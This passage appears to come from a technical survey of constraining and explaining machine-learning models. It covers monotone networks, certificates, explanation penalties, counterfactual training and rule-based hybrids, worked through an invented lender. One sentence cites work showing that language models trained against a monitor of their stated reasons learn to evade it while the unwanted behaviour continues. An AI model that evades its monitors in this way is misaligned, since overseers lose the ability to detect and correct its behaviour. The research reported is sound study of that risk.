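A network with S-shaped activations, which flatten at both ends, isn't limited to convex functions, but it is harder to train. A unit on a flat part of its curve responds so little that training gets almost no signal about how to change its weights. Runje and Shankaranarayana instead divide the units of a layer among the ReLU, its mirror image min(0, x), which bends the other way, and a version that is flat at both ends. They prove that such a network can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region, with at most as many layers as there are inputs.

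Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that four layers suffice for any number of inputs, provided that successive activations flatten out on opposite sides. They also found a way to let the weights take either sign. Each layer computes

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, σ is the activation and b a constant. With the ReLU, a weight of 2 contributes 2·max(0, x) and a weight of −2 contributes −2·max(0, −x). Both rise or stay level as x rises. Monotonicity is thus certain whatever the weights, and ordinary training methods work without modification.

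A lattice model stores a table of values at the corners of a grid and interpolates between them. With late payments running from 0 to 3 and debt from 20% to 40% of income, the lender could store 4% and 14% for light debt, and 8% and 28% for heavy debt. An applicant in the middle of both ranges would get the average of the four, 13.5%. The model is monotone in late payments as long as 14 is at least 4 and 28 is at least 8, and these simple inequalities are easy to enforce during training. But the table doubles in size with each added input, as *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) points out. For 28 inputs it would need over 268 million values. Deep lattice networks avoid this by combining many small lattices, though they still need a lot of parameters. On one loan dataset with 28 inputs, Runje and Shankaranarayana count 29,949 parameters for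 a deep lattice network and 177 for their own model.

Another construction, from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), limits the weights so that the network's output can never change faster than some rate λ. Adding λ times the constrained input to that output ensures that the total never falls as the input rises. The slope then lies between 0 and 2λ, so the developer has to choose λ large enough for 2λ to cover the steepest real effect in the data.

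*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses networks with an adjustable curve on every connection instead of a single weight. Each curve rises if its coefficients are in increasing order, which the researchers ensure by setting each coefficient to the previous one plus an exponential. A person can plot every curve, but a network with many layers of them is harder to interpret.

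### Training first and verifying afterwards

All these constructions exclude some monotone networks. One example is f(z) = 3·max(0, z) − 2·max(0, z − 1). Its slope is 0 below zero, 3 between zero and one, and 1 above one, so f never decreases. Because of the negative weight, −2, f becomes less steep as z passes one, which a ReLU network with only non-negative weights can't do.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the weights free and verify the result. They train the network to minimise

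prediction error + λ × (average squared size of any downward slope),

estimating the second term at 1,024 randomly chosen points in each training step. They then search for the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If it is zero or more, the network has its certificate. If not, they multiply λ by ten and train again.

The search is possible because a ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Each unit is either on or off, and the slope depends only on which units are on. The lowest slope can therefore be found by solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the example above, having the second unit on and the first off would give a slope of −2, but no z is both above one and below zero. Among the combinations that can occur, the lowest slope is 0, so the function passes.

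With 100 units in the first layer, the check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 on-off variables, although a solver that stops early can still certify the network if it has already shown that the slope can't be negative. For deeper networks, they train and check blocks of two layers at a time. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, but a network can be monotone even when one of its blocks is not.

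*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is as hard as certifying robustness (proving that small changes to an input can't change the result). The same solvers therefore apply to both tasks. Networks with S-shaped activations are even harder to check, so existing checkers either handle only networks made of flat pieces or sometimes fail to certify a monotone network.

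### Accuracy on the benchmarks

Most papers on monotone networks use the same few datasets. COMPAS holds the records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years. Four of its 13 inputs, all counts of earlier offences, are constrained. The loan dataset covers about half a million loans, and 5 of its 28 inputs are constrained. Every model in the table is monotone.

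| Method | COMPAS accuracy | Loan accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% |
| Non-negative weights, as tested in 2020 | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| Non-negative weights with S-shaped activations, as tested in 2025 | 69.3% | 65.2% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Penalty and certificate (2020) | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| Three activations (2022) | 69.2% | 65.3% |
| Weights of either sign (2025) | 69.5% | 65.4% |
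| Curves on connections (2026) | 69.6% | 65.5% |

The differences among the newer networks are tiny. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so 0.2 percentage points amount to two or three of them. Runje and Shankaranarayana also averaged only the best five of their ten runs, which makes their result look better. The two versions of the oldest method differ by two points on COMPAS, about the same as the gap between the best and worst of the other networks. When Sartor and colleagues gave the oldest method S-shaped activations, it performed nearly as well as their own network. Ease of training and the form of the guarantee are therefore better reasons for a lender to choose one of these methods than its rank in the table.

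These comparisons can't show how much accuracy a network loses by being monotonic, because none includes an unconstrained network. The few studies that do include one mostly find little or no loss. Liu and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with and without the constraint in an experiment on telling pairs of handwritten digits apart, but they applied the constraint to two learned features inside the network, not to the raw inputs. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) report in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that training with monotonicity can produce a better network than training without it.

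Krasnov and colleagues found the largest gap when they trained networks to reproduce invented monotone functions. With four inputs, the monotone network had a median squared error of 0.01 and the unconstrained one 105. The unconstrained network was therefore typically wrong by about 10, although the target function only took values between 0 and 1. An error that large suggests that the network was badly unstable, and a better-regulated one might have done much better. The researchers also knew the constraint was correct, because they had chosen the functions. The evidence on how much accuracy is lost is much stronger for trees, because it includes paired tests such as Koklev's on real credit data.

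### Hard and soft constraints

A trained model can never break a hard constraint, while a soft constraint only penalises violations during training. The monotone trees and the constructed networks have hard constraints. Liu and colleagues start with a soft constraint, but their certificate provides the same guarantee as a hard one.

The lender's own numbers show why a penalty alone isn't enough. Let p₂ and p₃ be the predictions for its heavy-debt borrowers with two late payments (40 people, default rate 30%) and with three (10 people, 20%), and suppose that training minimises

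40(p₂ − 0.30)² + 10(p₃ − 0.20)² + λ(p₂ − p₃)²,

where the last term applies only if p₂ is larger. The remaining gap is 0.10 / (1 + λ/8). With λ at 8, the predictions are 29% for Omar and 24% for Ines, so the lender still declines him and approves her. With λ at 72, they are 28.2% and 27.2%, and both applicants are refused, but a third late payment still lowers the risk by a point. No finite λ closes the gap completely. Liu and colleagues met the same difficulty. Their first penalty always left a slope slightly below zero somewhere, and they had to add a small safety margin.

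A penalty also has to be computed at particular points. Most methods use the training cases, so, as Sartor and colleagues note, the condition may fail for applicants unlike past borrowers. Liu and colleagues draw points from the whole range of inputs, which covers more of the possible cases, but the network can still violate the condition between those points. Later changes to the network can also reintroduce violations. For example, some developers estimate a network's uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the resulting predictions. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* points out that a penalty doesn't ensure that each of these altered networks is monotone, whereas the paper's own construction does.

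Soft constraints are still useful when the condition is a belief that can be revised in light of the data. If the lender's officers disagree, as they might over the credit limit, a mild penalty would push the model towards the majority's view but let strong evidence outweigh it. The lender wants no exceptions for late payments, so it needs a hard constraint there.

### Repairing the output

The lender could also train its model without constraints and correct the predictions afterwards. For each applicant, it would compute the prediction at the actual number of late payments and at every lower number, and use the highest. The corrected prediction can't fall as late payments increase, because each additional late payment only adds another prediction to choose from. The lender could instead compare the prediction at the actual number with those at every higher number, and use the lowest. For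 applicants with heavy debt, the two corrections compare with constrained training as follows.

| Late payments | Original | Repaired upwards | Repaired downwards | Trained with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 28% |

With a cut-off of 25%, Omar and Ines are both refused under the upward repair and both approved under the downward repair. The monotonicity condition doesn't determine which is right. Constrained training resolves this by pooling the two groups' data. Over the 100 borrowers with two or three late payments, at both levels of debt, the Brier score is 0.1610 with constrained training, 0.1613 with the upward repair and 0.1650 with the downward repair. The upward repair does almost as well as constrained training because it leaves the larger group's prediction unchanged.

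Repair only requires querying the model, and with one whole-number input it takes a few queries. With several continuous inputs, trying every lower value is impossible. For ordinary ReLU networks, Sivaraman and colleagues instead search for counterexamples, which are pairs of cases that break the rule, and they can guarantee monotone predictions when the model is used. Runje and Shankaranarayana object that the solvers are slow and depend on the network being piecewise linear. Sivaraman and colleagues also feed the counterexamples back into training with corrected targets, which leaves fewer violations to repair.

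Recalibration is a simpler adjustment that looks similar, but it doesn't work. Many developers recalibrate a model by passing its output through an increasing curve, so that a predicted 20% corresponds to an actual default rate of 20%. An increasing curve keeps the order of the predictions, so Ines, who started below Omar, stays below him or at best ties with him. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* states that adjustments after training give no guarantee. This is true of recalibration, but a repair that checks every lower value can give one.

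Explanations must also come from the repaired predictions. If the lender computes Ines's attribution from the original model, the attribution will explain a 20% score that she never received.

### Average curves and individual applicants

Developers often check a model's direction with a partial dependence plot. To draw one for late payments, they set every borrower's late payments to 0, leave everything else as it is, and average the predictions. They then do the same for 1, 2 and 3. The original lender's fault would show up in such a plot, because the risk dips at both levels of debt. But an average can also hide a fault. Suppose that half of another lender's borrowers are salaried and half are self-employed, and that its model makes these predictions:

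| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% |
| Average | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% |

The plot shows only the bottom row, which rises steadily even though each late payment lowers the risk for every self-employed borrower. It rises because the increase of 8 points in one group outweighs the decrease of 4 in the other. If both effects were 8 points, they would cancel and the plot would be flat, as if the model ignored late payments.

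Drawing a separate curve for each borrower would reveal this fault, but even individual curves can fail to show a violation of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS with a monotonicity penalty and found a person for whom the prediction looked monotone when they varied each constrained input alone, but rose when they lowered several of those inputs together.

For example, a model might give a 20% risk to an applicant with one late payment and one court judgment for debt. Removing either lowers the risk to 15%, so both of the applicant's curves slope the right way. But removing both raises it to 25%, which means that adding one blemish to a clean record wrongly lowers the risk. Neither curve shows this fault, because each varies one blemish while the other stays on the record. A curve drawn for somebody with a clean record would show it, if the developer's sample contains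 such a person.

A monotonicity constraint applies to every combination of the other inputs, including combinations that no past borrower had. With two inputs and eight possible cases, the lender can check every case. With more inputs, the lender needs a model that is monotone by construction or must formally verify its existing model. Plots of real borrowers can reveal violations, but they can't rule out violations for other combinations of inputs.

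## Training the model to rely on permitted reasons

A lender that wants its model to ignore the branch can delete that column from the data. Irrelevant material is harder to delete when its position varies, as with the snow behind the wolves, which can fill a different part of each photograph. Researchers therefore add a term to the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) that penalises the model when its explanation relies on something an expert has ruled out.

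### A penalty on the slope

The method goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For each training case n and each input d, an expert sets A_nd to 1 if the input should be irrelevant and to 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ²,

where x_nd is the value of input d in case n, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of outcome k, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The middle term measures how steeply the predictions change with the marked inputs. The last term is a standard one that discourages large parameters. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the slopes of irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the slopes of relevant ones should be.

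Among the lender's 200 borrowers with identical payment records and debts, 20% defaulted at the first branch (b = 1) and 10% at the second (b = 0). A model with log-odds of −2.20 + 0.81b reproduces both rates. With two outcomes, the slope inside the penalty is (1 − 2p) × 0.81, where p is the predicted risk. The slope is 0.49 at the first branch and 0.65 at the second, and the squares average 0.33. Using the branch lowers the average prediction error (the log loss) by only 0.01, from 0.42 to 0.41. With λ₁ at 1, the sum of the log loss and the penalty is lowest when the coefficient on b is about 0.02, which narrows the gap in predicted risk between the branches from 10 percentage points to about 0.3.

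Like other soft constraints, the penalty never eliminates the gap entirely, and the model can still use an unmarked postcode as a proxy for the branch. If an input should never be used for anyone, deleting it is simpler and more certain than penalizing its use.

The lender can't choose λ₁ by testing the model on held-out borrowers, because the same link between branch and default holds among them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ₁ reduced the model to random guessing.

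### Tests with planted shortcuts

To test the penalty, Ross and colleagues placed a grey square in a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalising the slopes on the squares brought accuracy back to that level.

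They also added four columns of flower measurements to 30 columns of cancer data. Accuracy averaged 92%, but fell to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test set. Networks trained with the penalty were almost equally accurate with and without those columns.

In both experiments the researchers had planted the shortcut, so they knew which inputs to mark as irrelevant. When the shortcut is unknown, they suggest training a model, marking the inputs with the steepest slopes as irrelevant, training again, and repeating. An expert then chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model already matched the accuracy on clean images, but a later one began to use the grey squares again.

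### Other attributions, and corrections by a user

A slope describes only the effect of very small changes to an input, so later work penalises other measures of importance. Pukdee and colleagues cite Rieger and others (2020), who trained a skin-cancer classifier to ignore misleading patches using a score for the importance of whole image regions.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, apply the penalty inside the network. They split the network at a chosen layer, find a direction in that layer's numbers that represents a concept, such as the background of a photograph, and penalise the squared response of the prediction to changes along that direction. The model can still represent the background, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on it. They tested this on pictures of birds in which the background always matched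 the type of bird during training, so nothing in the labels favoured relying on the bird over the background. Accuracy on the group of test images the model handled worst still reached its ceiling.

Marking inputs in advance is laborious, and a user may recognise a bad reason only on seeing it. Behrens, Teso and Mottin (2021), in *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations*, have the user correct the program in rounds. In each round, the program receives a case and returns a prediction with an explanation, and the user gives the pair a score. From past scores the program estimates what every possible pair would earn, and it picks the pair with the highest

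expected score + √β × uncertainty about that score.

The second part makes the program try pairs it knows little about, and β sets how often. If the user's standards stay fixed and the program's assumptions about them are flexible enough, the program's average shortfall from the best available score tends to zero.

That guarantee applies only to the user's scores. A physician might give the highest score to "pneumonia, because of fever and dry cough", and the program could learn to give this explanation for patients it had diagnosed from other information. The program chooses the explanation as a second output and does not calculate it from how the inputs affected the prediction. Penalties on slopes are safer in this respect because a slope is at least a property of the model.

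### When explanation constraints save data

By shrinking the set of permitted models, a constraint on explanations can reduce the number of labelled cases needed. Pukdee and colleagues calculate the effect for a linear model when an expert knows the direction of its weights to within an angle τ. A standard measure of how easily a set of models fits noise then shrinks by the factor

p sin τ + (1 − p)/2, with p = erf(√d sin τ / √2),

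where d is the number of inputs and erf is the error function from statistics. With 100 inputs and an angle of 10 degrees, the factor is 0.20. The measure falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the same bound on the error takes about one twenty-fifth as many. This compares upper bounds, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and a real lender shouldn't count on a saving of that size.

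The condition is harder to meet for a network with one hidden layer. The expert's slopes improve on the standard bound only if they are accurate to within two thirds of the average weight of a unit.

The benefit can disappear if the constraint excludes the most accurate models. A toy experiment by Ross and colleagues shows both effects. Two rules, one about the corners and a more complicated one about the top row, separated their coloured images equally well. When they penalised the network for relying on anything except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. When they instead penalised it for relying on the corners, it had to learn the harder rule, and its accuracy was lower until the training set was large enough.

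Even a correct constraint may fail to carry over to new cases. In experiments on invented data, Pukdee and colleagues found that a network trained with a plain penalty didn't satisfy the constraint nearly as well on new cases as one trained with their alternative, which repeats two steps:

1. Find a model that meets the constraint and agrees as closely as possible with the current model on unlabelled cases.
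2. Retrain the current model on the labelled cases and on the first model's predictions for the unlabelled ones.

For text from YouTube and Yelp, the constraints came from keyword rules, such as the rule that "delicious" signals a favourable review. Although keyword rules are often wrong, the two-step method was the most accurate with most amounts of labelled data. Its advantage is greatest when labels are scarce. In the experiment on invented data, training on the network's own predictions without any constraint did as well when there were plenty of labels.

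### A simple model for each case

Adding a penalty doesn't make the model easier to understand. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) instead builds the explanation into the prediction. The network takes one set of inputs, the context, and produces the weights of a linear model, which then makes the prediction from a second set of inputs that people can understand. To keep the linear models few and comparable, the network usually has to mix them from a short shared list.

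One task was to tell poor areas of Uganda from others, with satellite images as the context and 65 survey answers as the readable inputs. The network relied on two linear models, one mostly for urban areas and one mostly for rural ones, which gave quite different weights to facts such as the reliability of the water supply. It classified 81.5% of test areas correctly, compared with 75.7% for a single linear model on the survey answers and 77.4% for a small black-box network. There were only 142 test areas, so it classified about six more correctly than the black box did.

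Results on larger datasets also show little or no loss of accuracy. On a standard set of photographs, the error was 9.2% or 9.6%, depending on the readable inputs, compared with 9.4% for an ordinary network. In predicting how long 9,105 seriously ill patients would live, the relative error was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for a similar network without readable weights. Plotting the weights revealed that the patient data mistakenly included an input recording whether the patient had died in hospital.

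The weakness is in how the network chooses the linear model. Suppose the lender puts the branch in the context and late payments and debt in the readable part. The network could give the first branch a linear model with the same weights but a higher constant. Every applicant would see a calculation based only on late payments and debt, but the branch would still double the risk. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that the network's choice of linear model remains uninterpretable.

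In the extreme case, the context predicts the outcome so well that the network picks one linear model for everyone it expects to default and another for everyone else. The readable inputs then contribute nothing to the prediction. The proposed remedy is a term that rewards the network when the choice of linear model alone leaves the outcome uncertain. In the Ugandan task, this uncertainty was 77% of its maximum for one model and 72% for the other, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues take as grounds for confidence.

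The figures are less reassuring than they seem because, with two outcomes, they correspond to splits of about 77 to 23 and 80 to 20. Someone who knew only which linear model the network had picked could therefore predict the outcome correctly in nearly 80% of areas, close to the full network's 81.5%. The paper also proves a lower bound on how much the readable inputs contribute to accuracy, but with two outcomes this bound is never above zero.

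A more direct test is to corrupt the readable inputs. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise to these inputs and retrained their network, its accuracy fell, which shows that it had been using them. LIME, a common method that fits a simple model to a trained black box's predictions, still matched the black box almost perfectly using inputs that were essentially noise.

### Training for better counterfactuals

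A counterfactual shows a declined applicant the smallest change to their file that would win approval. The search for one often produces a file unlike any real borrower's, or one that requires a different age. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) change the model so that the search produces more useful results.

During training, they run the search for a sample of cases and compare each result with a real case from the approved group. The penalty is

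(model's approval score for the counterfactual) − (its approval score for the real case).

Training lowers the first score and raises the second, until the model approves only files that look like real approved ones. The method also trains the model on files from early in the search, which differ only slightly from the original and keep its label. This makes the model harder to fool with tiny changes. To protect an input such as age, the method gives the real case the same age as the counterfactual before comparing them, so age adds nothing to the penalty. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs, this lowers the model's sensitivity to age relative to other inputs.

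They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. The table shows the four that contain real tabular data. Cost is the size of the change needed when age must stay fixed, and sensitivity comes from integrated gradients, scaled for comparison.

| Dataset | Distance of counterfactuals from real cases | Cost with age fixed | Sensitivity to age, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | no clear change | no clear change | 0.74 → 0.48 |
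| California housing | −11% | −44% | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 0.16 → 0.71 |

Accuracy on unaltered test cases stayed about the same on every dataset except Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially. The search for counterfactuals also failed more often. On the census data, it found one for 68% of cases, down from 99%.

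On both credit datasets, the size of the changes applicants would need and the model's sensitivity to age moved in opposite directions. Applicants in the card data would need larger changes, although the model had stopped using age. In Give Me Some Credit, advice that leaves age alone required much smaller changes, but the model's sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. A lender that inspected only these counterfactuals would conclude that the protection had worked. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the data may violate the assumptions of their proof, that other parts of the loss may outweigh the protection, or that the reference point for the integrated gradients may not suit this dataset.

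### When the explanation complies and the model does not

The lender's branch shows how a model can escape a slope penalty altogether. Replace the log-odds of −2.20 + 0.81b with

−2.20 + 0.81(3b² − 2b³).

The slope in b is now 0.81 × 6b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and at b = 1. Every borrower belongs to one branch or the other, so the penalty is exactly zero, but the predictions are still 10% and 20%. The prediction rises only between b = 0 and b = 1, where there are no borrowers and so the penalty is never computed.

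The remedy here is to penalise the change in the prediction when the branch switches from 0 to 1, which captures the full change whatever the shape of the curve between them. Ross and colleagues avoided this kind of penalty because such penalties require a rule for replacing the original value. The rule is obvious for a branch but not for a patch of skin in a photograph. Using a different attribution method doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Pukdee and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, common attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to changed inputs.

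Penalties on a network's internal representation have a similar gap. *BiasFlow* (2026) compares three of them on photographs of faces. The first requires the direction that separates the classes to be perpendicular to the direction of the misleading attribute. This leaves information about the attribute within each class, which a final layer trained on biased data can still use. The second suppresses all variation along the misleading direction. It scored best on the paper's own measure of bias, but it also removed useful information and reduced accuracy in the worst-served group. The third removes the differences within each class that the first leaves behind. The comparison comes from a single training run.

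According to Fel and colleagues, the detector used in training can stop finding a concept because the concept has moved to a different direction, vanished from the layer, or survived in a nonlinear form that a linear detector can't read. They recommend fitting new detectors after training, including nonlinear ones. In most of their experiments, a new linear detector found the concept again, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, so a test of behaviour is still necessary. They also cite recent work on language models that write out their reasons, which found that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade the monitor while the unwanted behaviour continues.

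*UNMASK* (2026) describes a behavioural test for text classifiers that the lender could adapt. The test takes cases where the correct label contradicts the one that usually goes with a suspect cue, and checks whether the model wrongly predicts the usual label more often when the cue is present than when it is absent. The lender would take past borrowers who repaid and compare how often the model declines them at each branch. Borrowers at the two branches may also differ in other ways, so a gap is only a reason to look further. The lender can then switch only the branch in each file and see whether the prediction changes.

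## Working with a black box that cannot be retrained

A lender often cannot retrain its model. It may have bought the model from a company that keeps the code closed, or its risk committee may have approved one fixed version, so that any change would restart the approval process. The lender can still submit an applicant's file and read the prediction. With this access, it can add rules that decide some applications before they reach the model. It can also constrain the explanations that staff and applicants receive afterwards, although this changes no decisions.

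### Rules first, black box second

Tong Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, replaces the black box only where a few rules do about as well. A model of this kind, which Wang calls a Hybrid Rule Set, handles every case in the same order:

1. If the case meets any rule in the positive set, predict the outcome (for the lender, a default).
2. Otherwise, if it meets any rule in the negative set, predict no default.
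3. Otherwise, use the black box's prediction.

The program checks the rules for positive cases first, so a case that meets rules in both sets counts as positive. Fitting the rules requires past cases, their outcomes and the black box's predictions for them, but no knowledge of how the black box works.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 past cases and two rules that cover 600 of them. On those 600, the black box is right 552 times (92%) and the rules 549 times (91.5%). On the other 400, the hybrid uses the black box, which is right 340 times. The hybrid therefore makes three more errors than the black box alone, and overall accuracy falls from 89.2% to 88.9%. In general, the loss in accuracy is the share of cases the rules cover times the gap in accuracy on those cases, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 percentage points. More than three decisions may change, because the rules can also correct some of the black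 box's errors. If they correct 17 and make 20 new ones, 37 applicants get a different decision.

To choose the rules, Wang minimises

error rate + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × (share of cases covered).

With θ₁ at 0.005 and θ₂ at 0.05, each rule raises the score as much as five errors per 1,000 cases, and covering 600 of those cases lowers it as much as removing 30 errors. Lower scores are better. The black box alone scores 0.108, and the hybrid scores 0.111 + 0.010 − 0.030 = 0.091. A third rule that covered another 100 cases but added ten errors would raise the hybrid's score to 0.101, so the best model does not include it.

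The number of possible rule sets doubles with every candidate rule, so the program can't try them all. It first lists combinations of conditions that many cases share, and drops any that cover too few cases to offset their own penalty (in the example, fewer than five). Starting with no rules, it then changes one rule at a time. At each step it randomly chooses whether to remove a rule to simplify the model, add one to raise coverage, or correct a misclassified case. If a rule caused the error, the program removes that rule or adds a positive rule that overrides it. If the black box did, the program adds a rule that classifies the case correctly. It sometimes accepts a worse set of rules to avoid getting stuck, but keeps the best set found so far. The objective also limits the search. In the example, no set with more than 28 rules can beat a score of 0.091, even with perfect accuracy and full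 coverage.

### How much the rules can cover

Wang tested the method with several black boxes on five tasks and looked for the highest coverage that did not reduce accuracy. The ranges in the table are for different black boxes.

| Task | Black-box accuracy | Share covered without loss | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% | 3–4 |
| Delinquency among children | 90–91% | 61–82% | 1–2 |
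| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% | 1–2 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% | 4–5 |
| Favourable or unfavourable Yelp reviews | 76% | 43% | 2 lists of words |

These results come from the best of many models, which were compared on the test cases, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. Coverage also doesn't show which cases the rules handle. In one of the delinquency models, a single rule covers 78% of the children and predicts that none of them will offend, while every prediction that a child will offend still comes from the black box. A lender could similarly end up with readable rules for the easy approvals but no reasons for the refusals, which the law requires it to explain. It should therefore measure coverage separately for approvals and refusals.

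Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, extended the method and plotted accuracy against coverage, the share of cases handled by the rules, from the black box alone at 0% to a fully readable model at 100%. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. For delinquency, accuracy stays level or rises slightly until coverage reaches about 80%, then drops quickly. On the census income data, it is almost flat up to 50%. For predicting whether drivers will accept a coupon, or whether police will frisk someone they have stopped, accuracy falls steadily from the start as coverage increases.

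One of the hybrid census models covers 71.6% of people with two rules. Its accuracy is 85.0%, compared with 85.6% for the black box it partly replaces. But a decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves also reached 85.0%, and it covers everyone. On this task, the hybrid's only advantage over the tree is that its rules are shorter. A hybrid can help more on the coupon task, where the best black box reached 77.4% and the best readable model reached 67.8%.

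The loss in accuracy can also be large. Wang used a neural network to predict which online appeals for medical costs would raise less than a tenth of their target. With data from an appeal's first week, the network was right 96% of the time. Wang limited the rules to facts known at launch, so that people with little chance of success could look for money elsewhere sooner. In the resulting hybrid, seven rules handled 82% of appeals, and overall accuracy was 77%. If the network was still right on 96% of the remaining appeals, the rules were right on only about 73% of theirs.

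Some of those rules are easy to read but hard to justify. One predicts failure for any appeal launched in June, perhaps because the data ended in June 2018, before the last appeals had ended. In the delinquency data, Wang and Lin found a rule that counts it against children if they have been attacked and threatened with a weapon. A youth service might forbid that reason. The search doesn't forbid anything, but the rule is written down, so people can object to it.

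### Choosing rules that respect the condition

The invented lender's fault could easily reappear as a rule. Of its 20 past borrowers with three late payments, 17 repaid, so the rule "approve applicants with three late payments" is right for 85% of them and agrees with the black box on all 20. If the penalty per rule is small enough, the search could select this rule.

The lender can prevent this by deleting unsuitable candidate rules before the search starts. A refusal rule may set a minimum number of late payments but not a maximum, and an approval rule may set a maximum but not a minimum. Either kind may also ignore late payments. An extra late payment then can't take an applicant out of a refusal rule or into an approval rule. Because the program also checks refusals first, an extra late payment can turn a refusal into an approval only if the black box makes the decision both with and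 without it, since the condition is not enforced where no rule applies.

Wang and Lin's second type of hybrid uses a weighted sum of the inputs and two cut-offs. It predicts default for scores at or above the upper cut-off and no default for scores at or below the lower one, and leaves scores in between to the black box. Training minimises

prediction loss + α₁ × (complexity of the weights) + α₂ × (upper cut-off − lower cut-off),

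where the last term rewards coverage by narrowing the gap. Only one cut-off matters for each case. If the black box predicts default, the hybrid does too unless the score is below the lower cut-off, and if the black box predicts no default, only the upper cut-off can change the result. This makes the problem convex, so a standard method can find the best solution without getting stuck in a poor one. Fitting took about one minute on the census data, compared with 11 minutes for the rules. On the delinquency data, the linear version covered 85.5% of cases with the same accuracy, 90.6%, as a rule version that covered 80%, though it generally needs more inputs.

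The training method also allows restrictions on the weights. If the lender requires the weight on late payments to be non-negative, another late payment can never lower the score, and so can never move an applicant away from refusal by the score. For example, if the score is the number of late payments plus the debt percentage divided by 20, with cut-offs at 1.5 and 4.5, Ruth scores 1 and gets her loan, while Ines scores 5 and is refused. Omar scores 4, so his file goes to the black box, which puts his risk at 30%, and he is refused. Applicants with light debt and two or three late payments score 3 and 4, and the black box still gives them risks of 15% and 10%. The predicted risks that the loan officer reads therefore still violate the condition, although the decisions now respect it.

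### Rules that staff write themselves

A search for accurate rules will never produce one that refuses people like Ines, because only two of the ten past borrowers with her record defaulted. If the lender wants that rule anyway, its staff have to write it. They can start from a short list of rules that describe how the black box behaves, edit the ones that break a condition, and apply the edited rules before the model. The change takes effect at once, without retraining.

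The wording of the rule affects how many people who would repay are refused. A rule that refuses everyone with three or more late payments would have turned away 20 past borrowers, 17 of whom repaid. Limiting the rule to people with heavy debt would have turned away ten, eight of whom repaid, and would still have ensured that nobody gets a loan thanks to a late payment.

Staff can also edit the inputs and leave the decision to the model. If the lender enters three late payments as two, the model predicts a 30% risk for Ines and 15% for someone with the same record and light debt. These predictions match those from the upward repair described earlier and need only one query per applicant. This works here because the model's predictions rise correctly up to two late payments. With several faulty inputs, it would be hard to find substitute values that remove every violation.

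A layer of hand-written rules also needs maintenance. If the seller replaces the model, a rule that corrected the old model's decisions may distort the new model's. The lender should record how often each rule changes a decision and compare the outcomes when it can, though it will never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

When a rule makes the decision, the rule itself is a perfectly faithful explanation. For the remaining applicants, Wang suggests adding a post hoc explanation to the black box's prediction.

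### Leaving out impossible applicants

LIME fits its simple model to the black box's predictions for made-up cases similar to the applicant's, and some of these cases describe people who can't exist. Suppose a black box predicts these risks of default:

| | No working hours | Some working hours |
|---|---|---|
| No job | 30% | 90% |
| Job | 20% | 10% |

Nobody without a job works any hours, so the model had no training data for the top right cell, and the 90% there is arbitrary. If LIME gives all four cells equal weight, then in the best linear fit, having a job lowers the risk by 45 points and working hours raise it by 25. A constraint-driven version of LIME would use only the three possible cells. In its fit, having a job and working hours would each lower the risk by 10 points, which is correct for every real applicant.

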